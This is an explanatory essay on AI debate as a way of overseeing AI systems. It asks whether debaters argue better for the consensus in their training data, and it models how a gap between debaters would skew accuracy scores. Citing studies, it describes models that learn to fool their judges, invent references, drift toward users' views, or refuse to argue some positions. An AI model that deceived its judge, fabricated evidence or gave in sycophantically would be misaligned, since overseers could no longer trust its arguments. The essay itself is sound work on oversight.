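# Do AI debaters argue better for the consensus view in their training data?

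## What is AI debate, and what would make one side's debater stronger?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than whoever checks their work. Two language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions in words) argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge who knows less than they do, either a person or a weaker model, reads the argument and picks an answer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this as a way of training AI. They hoped that a model rewarded for winning debates would learn to be honest. Researchers have since tried debate on reading comprehension, mathematics, computer code and moral dilemmas. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems, and found that it learned to fool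 its judge much less than a model trained without an opponent.

AI debate depends on the debaters being evenly matched. If one is much better than the other, the judge may learn only who argues better, not who is right. This is a particular concern with language models because a model may argue more persuasively for whichever position is most common in its training data.

### The problem and the protocol

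Developers usually shape a model's behaviour by having people rate its answers and training it to produce more of what they rated highly. This works when the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters can't, the training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is.

Debate gives the rater a second expert to find flaws in the first expert's answer. An alleged flaw may be wrong, so the first expert gets to respond, and the two keep replying to each other. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program has picked a good move, but can ask another copy of the program for the best reply, then for the best reply to that, and count the score when the game ends.

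Here is how it might go on a factual claim. A judge with no medical training has to decide whether habitually cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The medical consensus is that it does not. Debater A has to argue that it does not, and debater B that it does. They write their statements at the same time, for three rounds, and each can see everything from the earlier rounds. (The exchange is invented, but the format is a common one.)

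In the first round, A explains that the pop comes from gas in the fluid around the joint, and that surveys have not found more arthritis among people who crack their knuckles. B replies that the habit strains the joint thousands of times, and that damage like that takes decades to appear. The judge may well prefer B at this point, because wear and tear sounds right. In the second round, A draws a prediction from B's argument. If the damage builds up over decades, older people with a lifelong habit should have more arthritis than others their age, and surveys of older people did not find this. B objects that those surveys were small and relied on people's memories. In the third round, A grants that they were small and asks for a survey that did find more arthritis. B has none and repeats the argument about strain, and the judge picks A.

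The judge only had to notice that one side had asked for evidence and the other had not supplied it, which required no knowledge of anatomy. But the outcome also depended on A thinking of the prediction about older people, and a weaker debater defending the same true answer could have lost.

In the original proposal, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Most experiments instead assign the sides, to test whether the judge finds the right answer when one debater argues well for the wrong one. As a result, one debater often has to defend an answer it would not have given.

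### What the 2018 proposal assumes

Irving and colleagues base AI debate on what they call the central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, since an opponent can easily win by refuting a lie. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

They also assume that the debaters are about equally strong. If one is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways that the other cannot refute. The central claim needs this assumption because it compares how hard it is to lie with how hard it is to refute a lie at a given level of skill. Their main theoretical result, which borrows from the theory of computation, needs it too. It shows that a judge who can only make quick checks could in principle settle a far larger class of problems by watching a debate, provided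 both sides play optimally.

The paper treats equal strength as easy to achieve, because both debaters can run on the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It then discusses speaking order, since going first or last might be an advantage. To correct for this, it suggests that both debaters could write at the same time, the debate could be held twice with the order swapped, or one side could get a handicap, as in Go. Its discussion of symmetry does not consider that two identical debaters might be unequal because of the answers they have to defend.

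### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether having an opponent makes a difference, researchers need to compare debate with a version that has none. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert. The expert is assigned the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and may write twice as much per turn as a debater so that the judge reads about the same amount in each round. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where a possibly dishonest expert tries to win a non-expert's approval.

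When human experts argued about short stories that the judges had not read, the judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. The difference disappeared when GPT-4 did the arguing. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection and did find a difference with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, and AI judges 76% and 54%.

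*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that consultancy can look artificially worse than debate when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. The paper instead lets the model argue for its own answer and lets a critic agree or disagree with it. On code and logic problems, debate still beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge, and made no difference in the other two. The same complaint applies to debates with assigned sides. If defending an answer it does not hold weakens a consultant, it presumably weakens a debater too, and only one of the two debaters has that disadvantage.

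### Win rate and Elo

The simplest measure of a debater's persuasiveness is its win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks its answer. Khan and colleagues note that some answers are easier to defend than others, so a debater that was assigned the easy ones would look better than it is. To correct for this, they rerun each debate with the sides swapped and average the two results, a procedure called flip-balancing.

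Suppose model X beats model Y in 80% of debates when X defends the consensus answers, and in 30% when the two swap sides. X's flip-balanced win rate is 55%, so X is slightly more persuasive. The consensus side won 80% of the time when X defended it and 70% when Y did, an average of 75%. Flip-balancing removes this large effect from the comparison of X with Y, as intended, but the effect is still present in every debate. Khan and colleagues also state that the comparison assumes debaters perform equally well across all questions.

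With many debaters it helps to give each one a single score. The Elo rating, which comes from chess, is fitted to wins and losses so that the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

Here E1 and E2 are the two ratings and p is the probability that debater 1 beats debater 2. Equal ratings give p = 0.5. If debater 1 is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and p is 1/1.56, or 64%.

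A model can also have different strengths depending on which side it defends. Khan and colleagues gave each model one rating for defending the correct answer and another for defending the incorrect one, as did *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In Khan and colleagues' debates, the same model rated higher when it defended the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for more persuasive models. They took this as a sign that telling the truth is easier than lying, at least about these stories.

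### Truth, consensus, text and prior

The correct side in such experiments is whichever one the dataset labels correct. For a question about a short story this is harmless. For a question about medicine or history, the label runs together several things that can come apart:

- The truth is how the world actually is.
- Expert consensus is the answer that most specialists accept. In practice it often supplies the label.
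- The training-text majority is the position that dominates the text a model learned from.
- The model's prior is the answer it gives consistently when someone simply asks it, before any debate.

The truth, expert opinion, the training data and the model's own answer usually agree. For example, the Earth goes round the Sun, astronomers accept this, nearly everything written on the subject repeats it, and any current model will give the same answer. We therefore can't tell from a debate on that question which of the four helped the winner.

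On popular misconceptions, training text can favor an answer that is false and contradicts expert consensus. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common false belief. Asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered that you may develop arthritis, which is false and contradicts the consensus. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the training text. Their evidence was that larger models, which learn the patterns of their text better, were generally less truthful on these questions. This evidence is indirect, since nobody counted how often the training text links knuckle cracking to arthritis. Their standard of truth is also close to expert consensus in practice, because they ask for the kind of support that a scientific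 article or Wikipedia would require.

Newer models often reject popular myths instead. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) tested four models on 50 myths, including the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. The models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths, while people in earlier surveys accepted 51% to 63%. So a belief that is common among people can be rare among models. It is unclear whether such a belief is also rare in the training text, because most developers do not disclose that text. Koopman and Zuccon could not tell whether it mostly repeats the myths or debunks them.

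A model's preference for a claim also depends on more than how often the claim appears in its training text. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. A model that only copied the frequencies in its text would have given the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model gave it 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one coherent false rule, the preference for the correct answer disappeared. The models were tiny and the tasks were arithmetic-like, but the finding may also apply to popular misconceptions, which are much more like a coherent false rule than like random errors.

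The prior is the easiest of the four to measure, but asking a model once is not enough. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model's answer changed, which left 145. They still describe their method as relatively weak.

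The model's prior matters for debate because it determines whether a debater is lying, in the ordinary sense of saying what you believe to be false. A debater that believes a false view is not lying when it defends that view, and may argue as well as its opponent. When the model's prior is wrong, the debater arguing for the correct answer has to argue against its own view.

### How two copies of one model can be unequal

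Using the same weights for both debaters makes them equally skilled, but it doesn't make their positions equally easy to defend. Similarly, a chess program playing against itself is exactly as good as its opponent, but White will still win if it starts with an extra queen.

The 2018 paper contains a small example of this. Its judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, three chosen by an honest player and three by a liar. Both players used the same search procedure to choose their pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time, but the successful lies were concentrated on particular digits, and it was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this happened because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. To show that a digit is not an 8, a player needs to point to a dark spot where an 8 would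 have a stroke, so the honest player lacked the evidence it needed even though it was as skilled as in other games.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used one set of weights for both the model proposing a solution and the critic attacking it. In early runs with no word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance. The imbalance was between roles, so it isn't evidence about consensus views, but it shows that shared weights don't guarantee an even contest.

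A language model argues from what it absorbed in training, such as examples, studies, stock rebuttals and practised ways of putting a point. It may have far more of this material for one answer than for the other. It may also be less willing to argue one side. Koopman and Zuccon asked for a short passage supporting each of the 50 myths, but got refusals on eight and had to reword the request. These refusals show that willingness to argue can depend on the side, though they don't show that the arguments for that side would be weak.

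### The question

The debater defending the expert consensus (the consensus side) could keep beating the debater opposing it (the dissenting side) for three reasons. First, its answer may be true, and true answers may be easier to defend. This is the truth advantage that debate relies on. Second, the judge may tend to pick one answer whatever the debaters say, which is the judge's lean. Irving and colleagues worried that a person who already believes a falsehood might not give it up for any argument. Third, there may be a strength gap, which is anything else that makes the consensus side more persuasive for reasons other than being right. An ordinary win rate combines all three effects.

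The question is whether one side's debater is stronger and whether the training text causes the difference. Suppose two copies of one model argue opposite sides of a question on which most experts agree, with the same judge, the same word limits and no advantage from speaking order. Does the copy on the consensus side win more often than the truth of its answer and the judge's lean can explain? Does that excess grow as the answer becomes more dominant in the training text?

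## Why might a model argue better for the majority view in its training text?

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Post-training then teaches it to be helpful, honest and cautious. Either stage could make the consensus side's debater stronger. The model may have learned more arguments for that side, or it may write familiar text better. It may also have learned to be reluctant to argue the other side, or it may gradually return to its default view as the debate goes on.

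*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) tested voice conversations about feminism and found that the model's persuasiveness depended on the stance it had to take. The paper theorises that positions in line with a model's training gain coherence "regardless of merit". The experiment did not separate the possible causes, but other experiments could, because each cause would produce different results.

### Supply

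A debater without documents depends on its memory, and it should remember best the examples, figures and rebuttals that its training text repeats most.

In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the subject of the question. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) studied OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that OLMo recalled it correctly.

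More recently, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. Since they could not see the training text, they used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a stand-in for its frequency. Reference quality rose with that number in 37 of the 38 models. For 16 models of known size, they fitted this formula:

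quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters (learned weights) in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. A model with 70 billion parameters should score about 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.25 on a topic with a thousand. The formula explains about 60% of the variation.

These numbers compare different topics, whereas debaters argue two sides of the same topic. The study's citation counts are more relevant. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so smaller models recall mainly the most-cited papers. Dissenting papers presumably get fewer citations on most questions, so they would be the first papers a smaller model fails to recall, though critics may cite a notorious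 one often.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Collapse*, compared essays that people wrote for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five models. When asked for varied essays, the five models together produced 98.1% of the main arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. This fits the idea that models more readily produce arguments that are common in their training text. However, the study counted an argument as common if a few invited writers shared it, and such an argument may not be common in training text. Even when the models were given a writer's main argument, much as a debater is assigned a side, their supporting reasons were far less varied than people's.

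However, a model that has seen the relevant material doesn't always use it well. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on the findings of policy studies and found no detectable link between how often a study had been cited and the models' accuracy. Models were right only 39% of the time about a famous experiment in which fining parents for collecting their children late from daycare made more of them late. The paper's explanation is that the models had absorbed the knowledge but failed to apply it when the answer was counter-intuitive.

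If supply causes the strength gap, giving both debaters equally good files of evidence should shrink it. But the experimenters would have to check that the debaters used the files. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that the more frequent a fact is, the more often models give the memorised answer when the prompt contradicts it. A dissenting debater might therefore neglect the evidence in its file.

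### Fluency

Models also do better when the correct output is probable text, even on tasks where that should make no difference. For example, decoding a shift cipher means moving every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, whatever the message. Yet *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

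McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the test with o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Reasoning training had reduced the effect but not removed it. The model's accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable, and it tended to reason for longer on improbable ones.

Familiar wording still affects newer models. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models classic probability puzzles, then disguised versions with the same structure. Accuracy fell by more than 20% on average, and models that did not reason step by step did worst. Several models also repeated a famous puzzle's answer on an altered version where it was wrong.

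A dissenting debater also has the difficulty of reasoning from a premise that most of its training text rejects. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar problem with prompts that changed the order of arithmetic operations. A small model's accuracy dropped from 74.8% to 41.2% because it kept applying the usual order.

This may not carry over to debate, because a debater can make a case in many ways, while a cipher has only one correct output. The instruction to defend a side also changes which text is probable. After a request to argue that the Earth is flat, flat-Earth arguments usually come next.

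An experiment could separate the effect of fluency from that of the supply of evidence by giving both debaters all the evidence they need and varying only the wording of the dispute. If the consensus side's advantage shrinks when the same facts appear in unfamiliar terms, fluency was contributing to it. Extra time to reason should also help the dissenting side more than the consensus side.

### Post-training

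If post-training has taught a model to be honest and careful, it may treat defending a claim that most experts reject as dishonest or careless. It might then hedge, concede early or refuse, even if it could produce good arguments for the claim.

This reluctance can produce a strength gap only if it is one-sided. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios about different countries. Two Qwen models rejected the premise for only one country in 22.3% and 14.2% of the main pairs, while the other models did so in at most 2.8%. Kim and colleagues found that models' essays on yes-or-no questions took a strong stance less often than people's (63.4% versus 76.1%), but general hedging gives neither debater an advantage if it affects both equally.

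Models may also refuse outright less often in debates than in ordinary conversations. In *MillStone* (2025), refusals on controversial issues disappeared once the researchers added arguments to the prompt, even when those arguments were balanced. A debater's prompt always includes its opponent's arguments from the second round on. Debaters could still hedge or concede, and researchers could count both in the transcripts.

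If post-training causes the gap, it should appear on topics developers treat as sensitive, such as vaccine safety, and not in an obscure dispute about beetle classification, even if the text on beetles is just as lopsided. The gap should also shrink if the same model debates before post-training, although models at that stage follow instructions poorly. A gap caused by supply or fluency would remain, because a model learns most of its facts, and which sentences are probable, during pretraining. Post-training uses far less text. For OLMo 3, the pretraining collection is about four terabytes and the first post-training set is about three gigabytes.

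Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, examined which stage of training a model's opinions come from. They sampled the training documents of three open models, classified their stances on eight policy issues, and compared these with the models' answers to 239 political statements. The average correlation between the documents' stances and the models' answers was 0.88. For OLMo 3, the only model with data from every stage, the correlation was already about 0.91 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after the first post-training step. Post-training data had about four to six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with roughly two in pretraining data, so post-training may strengthen a lean that pretraining has already created. The evidence is rough because it covers only eight issues, and it can't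 show that the text caused the opinions. The study also measured which side models agree with, not how well they argue for it.

The remedy depends on the stage of training at which the imbalance arises. Developers can address one-sided reluctance by changing post-training, as *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) proposes for paired left-wing and right-wing topics, but that would not supply arguments the model never learned. Making models bigger is a slow way to supply them, since Smith and colleagues estimate that good recall on a topic with 32 scholarly works would take about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times the largest model they tested. For very rare topics, they recommend letting the model look things up instead.

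### Drift toward the model's own view

A debater may open strongly for its assigned side but argue for it less strongly as the debate goes on. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence of this in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democrat characters, then told copies of the model to play them in debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They told a third "default" agent only "You are an American" and used its answers to measure the model's own view.

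The agents spoke in turn. Before the debate and after each round, every agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the transcript so they would not influence the debate, and averaged them over 40 runs of each setup. The main results came from GPT-3.5, and two smaller models behaved similarly.

The default agent's ratings barely changed, while the Republican and Democrat agents moved toward them. On three topics the default agent leaned toward the Democrat's position, and the Republican agent shifted considerably. On illegal immigration the default agent didn't clearly favor either side, and the two partisans ended up near the middle. Most of the movement came in the first round. Removing the default agent made little difference, so the partisans weren't simply yielding to a third speaker. Two Republican agents debating each other also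 became more moderate, whereas like-minded people tend to become more extreme.

To change the model's own view, the researchers then collected 20 answers from a partisan agent to each of 100 political questions and trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on those 2,000 answers. When they reran the debates with the original characters, all the agents shifted in the direction of the new training. After Republican training, for example, they took climate change less seriously and illegal immigration more seriously.

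The default agent's rating of racism fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many weights the training adjusted. An extra step that taught the model to prefer Republican answers over Democrat ones lowered the rating to 0.4. The stronger versions of the simple training also reduced the model's score on a test of broad knowledge from 59.0% to as low as 48.6%. With the extra step, the score was 57.0%.

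This is unusually good evidence of cause and effect, because the instructions stayed the same and only the underlying model changed. It also counts against the idea that debaters drift toward the truth, since the retrained agents moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change. However, the ratings are the agents' own reports, which don't measure how well they argued. A person can argue a case well while doubting it, and no judge decided who won these debates.

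Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five models and had a separate model score each statement from 1 to 7 for agreement with a claim. These scores measure what the debaters wrote, so they are closer to what a judge would see. The partisan agents had ten rounds, between opening and closing statements, to win over a neutral agent. Republican agents generally moved toward the neutral position, while Democrat and neutral agents mostly held theirs. When the researchers announced the closing statement, Republican agents shifted further toward the Democrats.

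The pattern had exceptions. On gun violence, one Republican agent softened its position at first and then hardened it. Unlike Taubenfeld and colleagues, Bandaru and colleagues also found that some groups of like-minded agents grew more extreme, but only when a neutral agent was present.

Both studies used models that are now old. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested much newer ones, including three from the GPT-5.6 family, in debates on 50 opinion questions. Their final answers matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons, even though some turns came with instructions to be hostile. These models were defending their own opinions, so the result doesn't show whether they would stick to an assigned side. It does suggest that argument rarely changes a current model's prior, so a debater assigned to oppose its prior might drift back to it.

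One possible cause is that models follow their instructions less closely as a conversation goes on. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), models told to be sarcastic or cold gradually returned toward their usual manner. Many AI debates last only three rounds, which leaves less time for such drift, although Taubenfeld and colleagues saw the biggest shift right at the start.

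A model may also shift toward the views of whoever it is talking to. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that models kept the same position through five turns in only 31.5% of 300 sampled conversations. When the simulated user had an opinion, the model started with a different position and ended up agreeing with the user in 44% of conversations. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) pressed models on claims they had firmly rejected, and every model eventually conceded or suspended judgement, typically within three to eight turns. In a debate, this kind of pressure would weaken the consensus side as well.

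If drift toward the prior is responsible, the consensus side's advantage should grow from round to round. Using a fresh copy of the model for each speech, with its instructions repeated, should slow that growth. An advantage from supply or fluency should already be visible in the opening statements. When a model's prior disagrees with the majority of its training text, drift would favour the minority position, while supply or fluency would still favour the majority.

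### What could favour the dissenting side

A debater that lacks real evidence can invent some. In Smith and colleagues' test, 42% of the references given by the 8-billion-parameter Llama could not be verified at all, and eight of the nine political science references from one smaller model were the same book with different years. Models invented references more often on topics with little literature. A judge who can't look anything up may find a precise but fictional study more convincing than an honest admission of uncertainty. The opponent can challenge the study, but must first suspect that it doesn't exist. If post-training makes a model more honest only when it defends the consensus, the dissenting side could even have an advantage.

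The available evidence suggests that automated judges prefer common arguments. Kim and colleagues had six automatic evaluators compare essays making common arguments with essays making unique ones, and all six favoured the common arguments, usually in 60% to 75% of debates. This preference would be part of the judge's lean rather than the debater's strength. Human judges may not share it, and dissenting arguments may sound fresher to them, particularly if they have heard the standard case many times.

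A minority position can have a large literature. People who reject the consensus on vaccines or climate change have written a great deal, much of it arguing against the mainstream case. Scientists who accept the consensus often see no reason to answer every objection. A model could therefore have more rebuttals to draw on when arguing the dissenting side, even though most of its training text supports the consensus.

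Pretraining doesn't reliably weed out such a literature if it is consistent. In Krestnikov's mathematics experiments, the right answer's share of the probability fell from about 55% to 43% when the models could learn which wrong answer to expect. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on surprising truths and common misconceptions, and found that their ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true rose and fell during pretraining. A large, coherent body of argument for its side may therefore be what helps a debater, whether or not that side is the majority.

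## How would a stronger consensus-side debater distort measured accuracy?

We can work out how a strength gap between debaters would affect reported accuracy without knowing what causes the gap. A small model with invented numbers is enough to illustrate the effect and show which conclusions a test can support.

### A model of one verdict

The model uses log-odds. If the judge picks an answer with probability p, the log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). An even chance gives 0, a 70% chance gives about 0.85, and a 30% chance gives about −0.85. Elo ratings measure the same thing in different units. One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points.

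Let t be the truth advantage, s the strength gap and c the judge's lean towards the consensus. The log-odds that the judge picks the consensus answer are:

- t + s + c when the consensus is right
- −t + s + c when the consensus is wrong

The sign of t changes because the truth is now on the other side. The signs of s and c stay the same, because neither depends on which answer is true.

Debate relies on t being large. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) starts from the idea that the side that is right "will generally have access to more and better arguments". In its model, the true state of the world determines what each debater can argue. A language model's arguments also depend on what people have written, which is why s is needed too.

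An experiment with human judges gives a rough idea of how large s could be. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated debates about short detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon, extra length or fallacies. They rewrote the correct side in some debates and the wrong side in others, so the effect of the rewriting did not depend on the truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and the rewriting moved their verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points. If the original debates were about even, that is a log-odds shift of about 0.35, or 60 Elo points. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary differences in style may matter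 less.

The judge's lean can be much larger. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave an AI judge either a true or a false general belief about a little-known technology, then showed it a debate on a related claim. Judges with the true belief picked the right answer 93.4% of the time (log-odds of 2.66), and judges with the false belief 8.1% (−2.43). Half the difference between these log-odds, about 2.5, is the lean the belief created, and half their sum, about 0.1, is everything else that favoured the true answer. This is an extreme case, because the prompt told the judge to answer from the assigned point of view unless the debate gave it strong reasons not to.

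### What a consensus-labelled test can measure

Suppose most experts accept the correct answer to every question in a test, and the judge picks that answer in 70% of debates. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then about 0.85, so t + s + c = 0.85, but the three values can't be determined separately from this result. Running more debates would make the estimate of the sum more precise but still wouldn't show how much each term contributes.

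How the 0.85 divides among t, s and c matters when the consensus is wrong. The log-odds of a correct verdict are then t − (s + c), which equals 0.85 − 2(s + c). Any strength gap or lean is subtracted twice, once to remove its contribution to the test result and once because it now favors the wrong answer.

| s + c | t | Accuracy where the consensus is right | Accuracy where the consensus is wrong |
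|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.4 (about 70 Elo points) | 0.45 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.85 (about 148 Elo points) | 0 | 70% | 30% |

In the second row, the judge is right about half the time when the consensus is wrong. In the third, the truth has no influence on the verdict, but the test score is still 70%.

Flip-balancing evens out differences between two models but leaves t + s + c unchanged. Pairing a model with an identical copy of itself does the same. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) uses this pairing to measure a judge's accuracy on questions about short stories.

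Even when no answer is correct and t drops out, s and c are hard to tell apart. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a panel of AI judges decided 60 debates on topics the researchers chose to be balanced. The side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. The opposition may have argued better, or the judges may have preferred it regardless of what it argued. The researchers could not explain the result.

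Psychologists have a similar problem with hearing tests. If every trial included a tone, someone who always claimed to hear it would get a perfect score. Signal detection theory, which *Can we trust the judge?* proposes for modelling the judges of AI debates, deals with this by including trials without a tone. Comparing the two kinds of trial separates the ability to hear the tone from a general readiness to say yes. In a debate, t corresponds to the ability to hear the tone, and s + c to the readiness to say yes. The equivalent of a trial without a tone is a question on which the consensus is known to be wrong, and a test labelled by consensus contains no such questions.

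A judge who always sides with the consensus would score 100% on a test whose labels follow expert consensus. Elasky and colleagues warn that plain accuracy rewards judges who default to one verdict, so they use a measure that gives equal weight to the correct and incorrect answers being judged. That measure would expose a judge who approves everything, but not one who always follows the experts, because that judge's verdicts would match every label.

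### When some of the labels are wrong

Now suppose that 5% of the consensus answers are false and nobody knows which. One protocol responds only to truth, with t = 0.85 and s + c = 0. It is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Its score against the labels is lower, because its correct verdicts on the mislabelled questions count as mistakes:

0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30% = 68%

The other protocol responds only to consensus, with t = 0 and s + c = 0.85. It picks the consensus answer 70% of the time, so it scores 70%. That is higher than the first protocol's score, even though by the same calculation it is right less often, only 68% of the time.

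Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that the new test usually looks worse than it is if the two tests make unrelated errors, but can look better than it is if they tend to make the same ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the new test detects 80% of cases and the older test detects half. If both tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%. Language models may well share the errors of expert labels, since they learned from what experts wrote. Statistical corrections don't help much here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several in simulations, and all of them performed poorly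 when the two tests' errors were related.

Wrong labels put protocols in the wrong order less often than one might think. With 5% of labels wrong, a protocol's score can differ from its true accuracy by at most five points in either direction, so the order of two protocols is correct whenever their scores are more than ten points apart. Wrong labels also tend to lower every system's score. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models understand code efficiency, deliberately corrupted up to about 15% of its labels, and very few pairs of models changed places. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a set of difficult images and found a correlation of 0.90 between the old and new rankings of models, where 1 means identical rankings.

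However, the errors cancel only if they affect every system about equally. *RePOPE* (2025) corrected the answer key of a test that asks whether an object appears in a picture. The original errors were unevenly spread between "yes" and "no" answers, and models differ in how often they answer "yes", so correcting the errors changed the ranking on the test's main measure. Errors would similarly have unequal effects on debate protocols that differ in s + c.

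An accurate average can also hide large errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, correcting the labels on one group of images changed a model's accuracy only from 64.3% to 65.3%, even though 13% of its apparent successes had been wrong and 26% of its apparent errors had been right. Similarly, the true accuracies of the two invented protocols are two points apart overall but 40 points apart where the consensus is wrong.

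Theoretical guarantees for debate can have the same weakness. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), an earlier protocol guarantees only that trained debaters will be honest on all but a small fraction of questions. Those exceptions could be mostly questions on which the consensus is wrong. The paper's own protocol is meant to make honesty the best strategy on every question.

### Isn't it better to defer to the experts?

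The obvious objection is that the consensus is usually right, so a judge who leans towards it will usually be right too. In *The Consensus Rule*, Cheng makes this case for courts, where jurors listen to rival experts much as a debate judge listens to rival models, and argues that non-experts should defer to the expert community instead of trying to work out the science themselves. Worsnip notes in *Deference to Experts* that many political commentators similarly think the public should defer to experts more than it does.

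The arithmetic strongly supports the objection. Suppose experts agree on 1,000 questions and are wrong about 50. Someone who always defers to them gets 950 right. The protocol that responds only to truth, at 70% accuracy, overturns 285 correct answers and fixes 35 mistaken ones. If s + c is 0.4, it still overturns 285 but fixes only about 26.

More generally, let e be the share of questions on which the consensus is wrong, a the protocol's accuracy where the consensus is right, and w its accuracy where the consensus is wrong. Deference wins when

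(1 − e)(1 − a) > e × w

The left side is the share of correct answers that the debate would overturn, and the right side is the share of mistakes it would fix. With the numbers in the table, the consensus must be wrong more than 30% of the time for debate to beat deference when s + c is 0, more than 37% when it is 0.4, and more than 50% when it is 0.85. When nearly all the specialists in a large field agree, the consensus is probably wrong less than 5% of the time.

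A single verdict against the consensus shouldn't change anyone's mind. If the consensus is wrong 5% of the time, the odds before the debate are 19 to 1 in its favour. When s + c is 0, the dissenting side is about 2.3 times (70/30) as likely to win if the consensus is wrong as if it is right, so a dissenting win lowers the odds to about 8 to 1. When s + c is 0.4, the odds fall only to about 11 to 1. When it is 0.85, they stay at 19 to 1 because the verdict carries no information.

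Holding several debates on the same question solves this only if t is larger than s + c. The majority verdict of a great many independent debates will be right if each has a 51% chance of reaching the truth, but wrong if each has a 49% chance. Adding judges has the same limitation when they lean the same way. Carro and colleagues enlarged their panels of AI judges from three to seven and found no reliable gain in accuracy.

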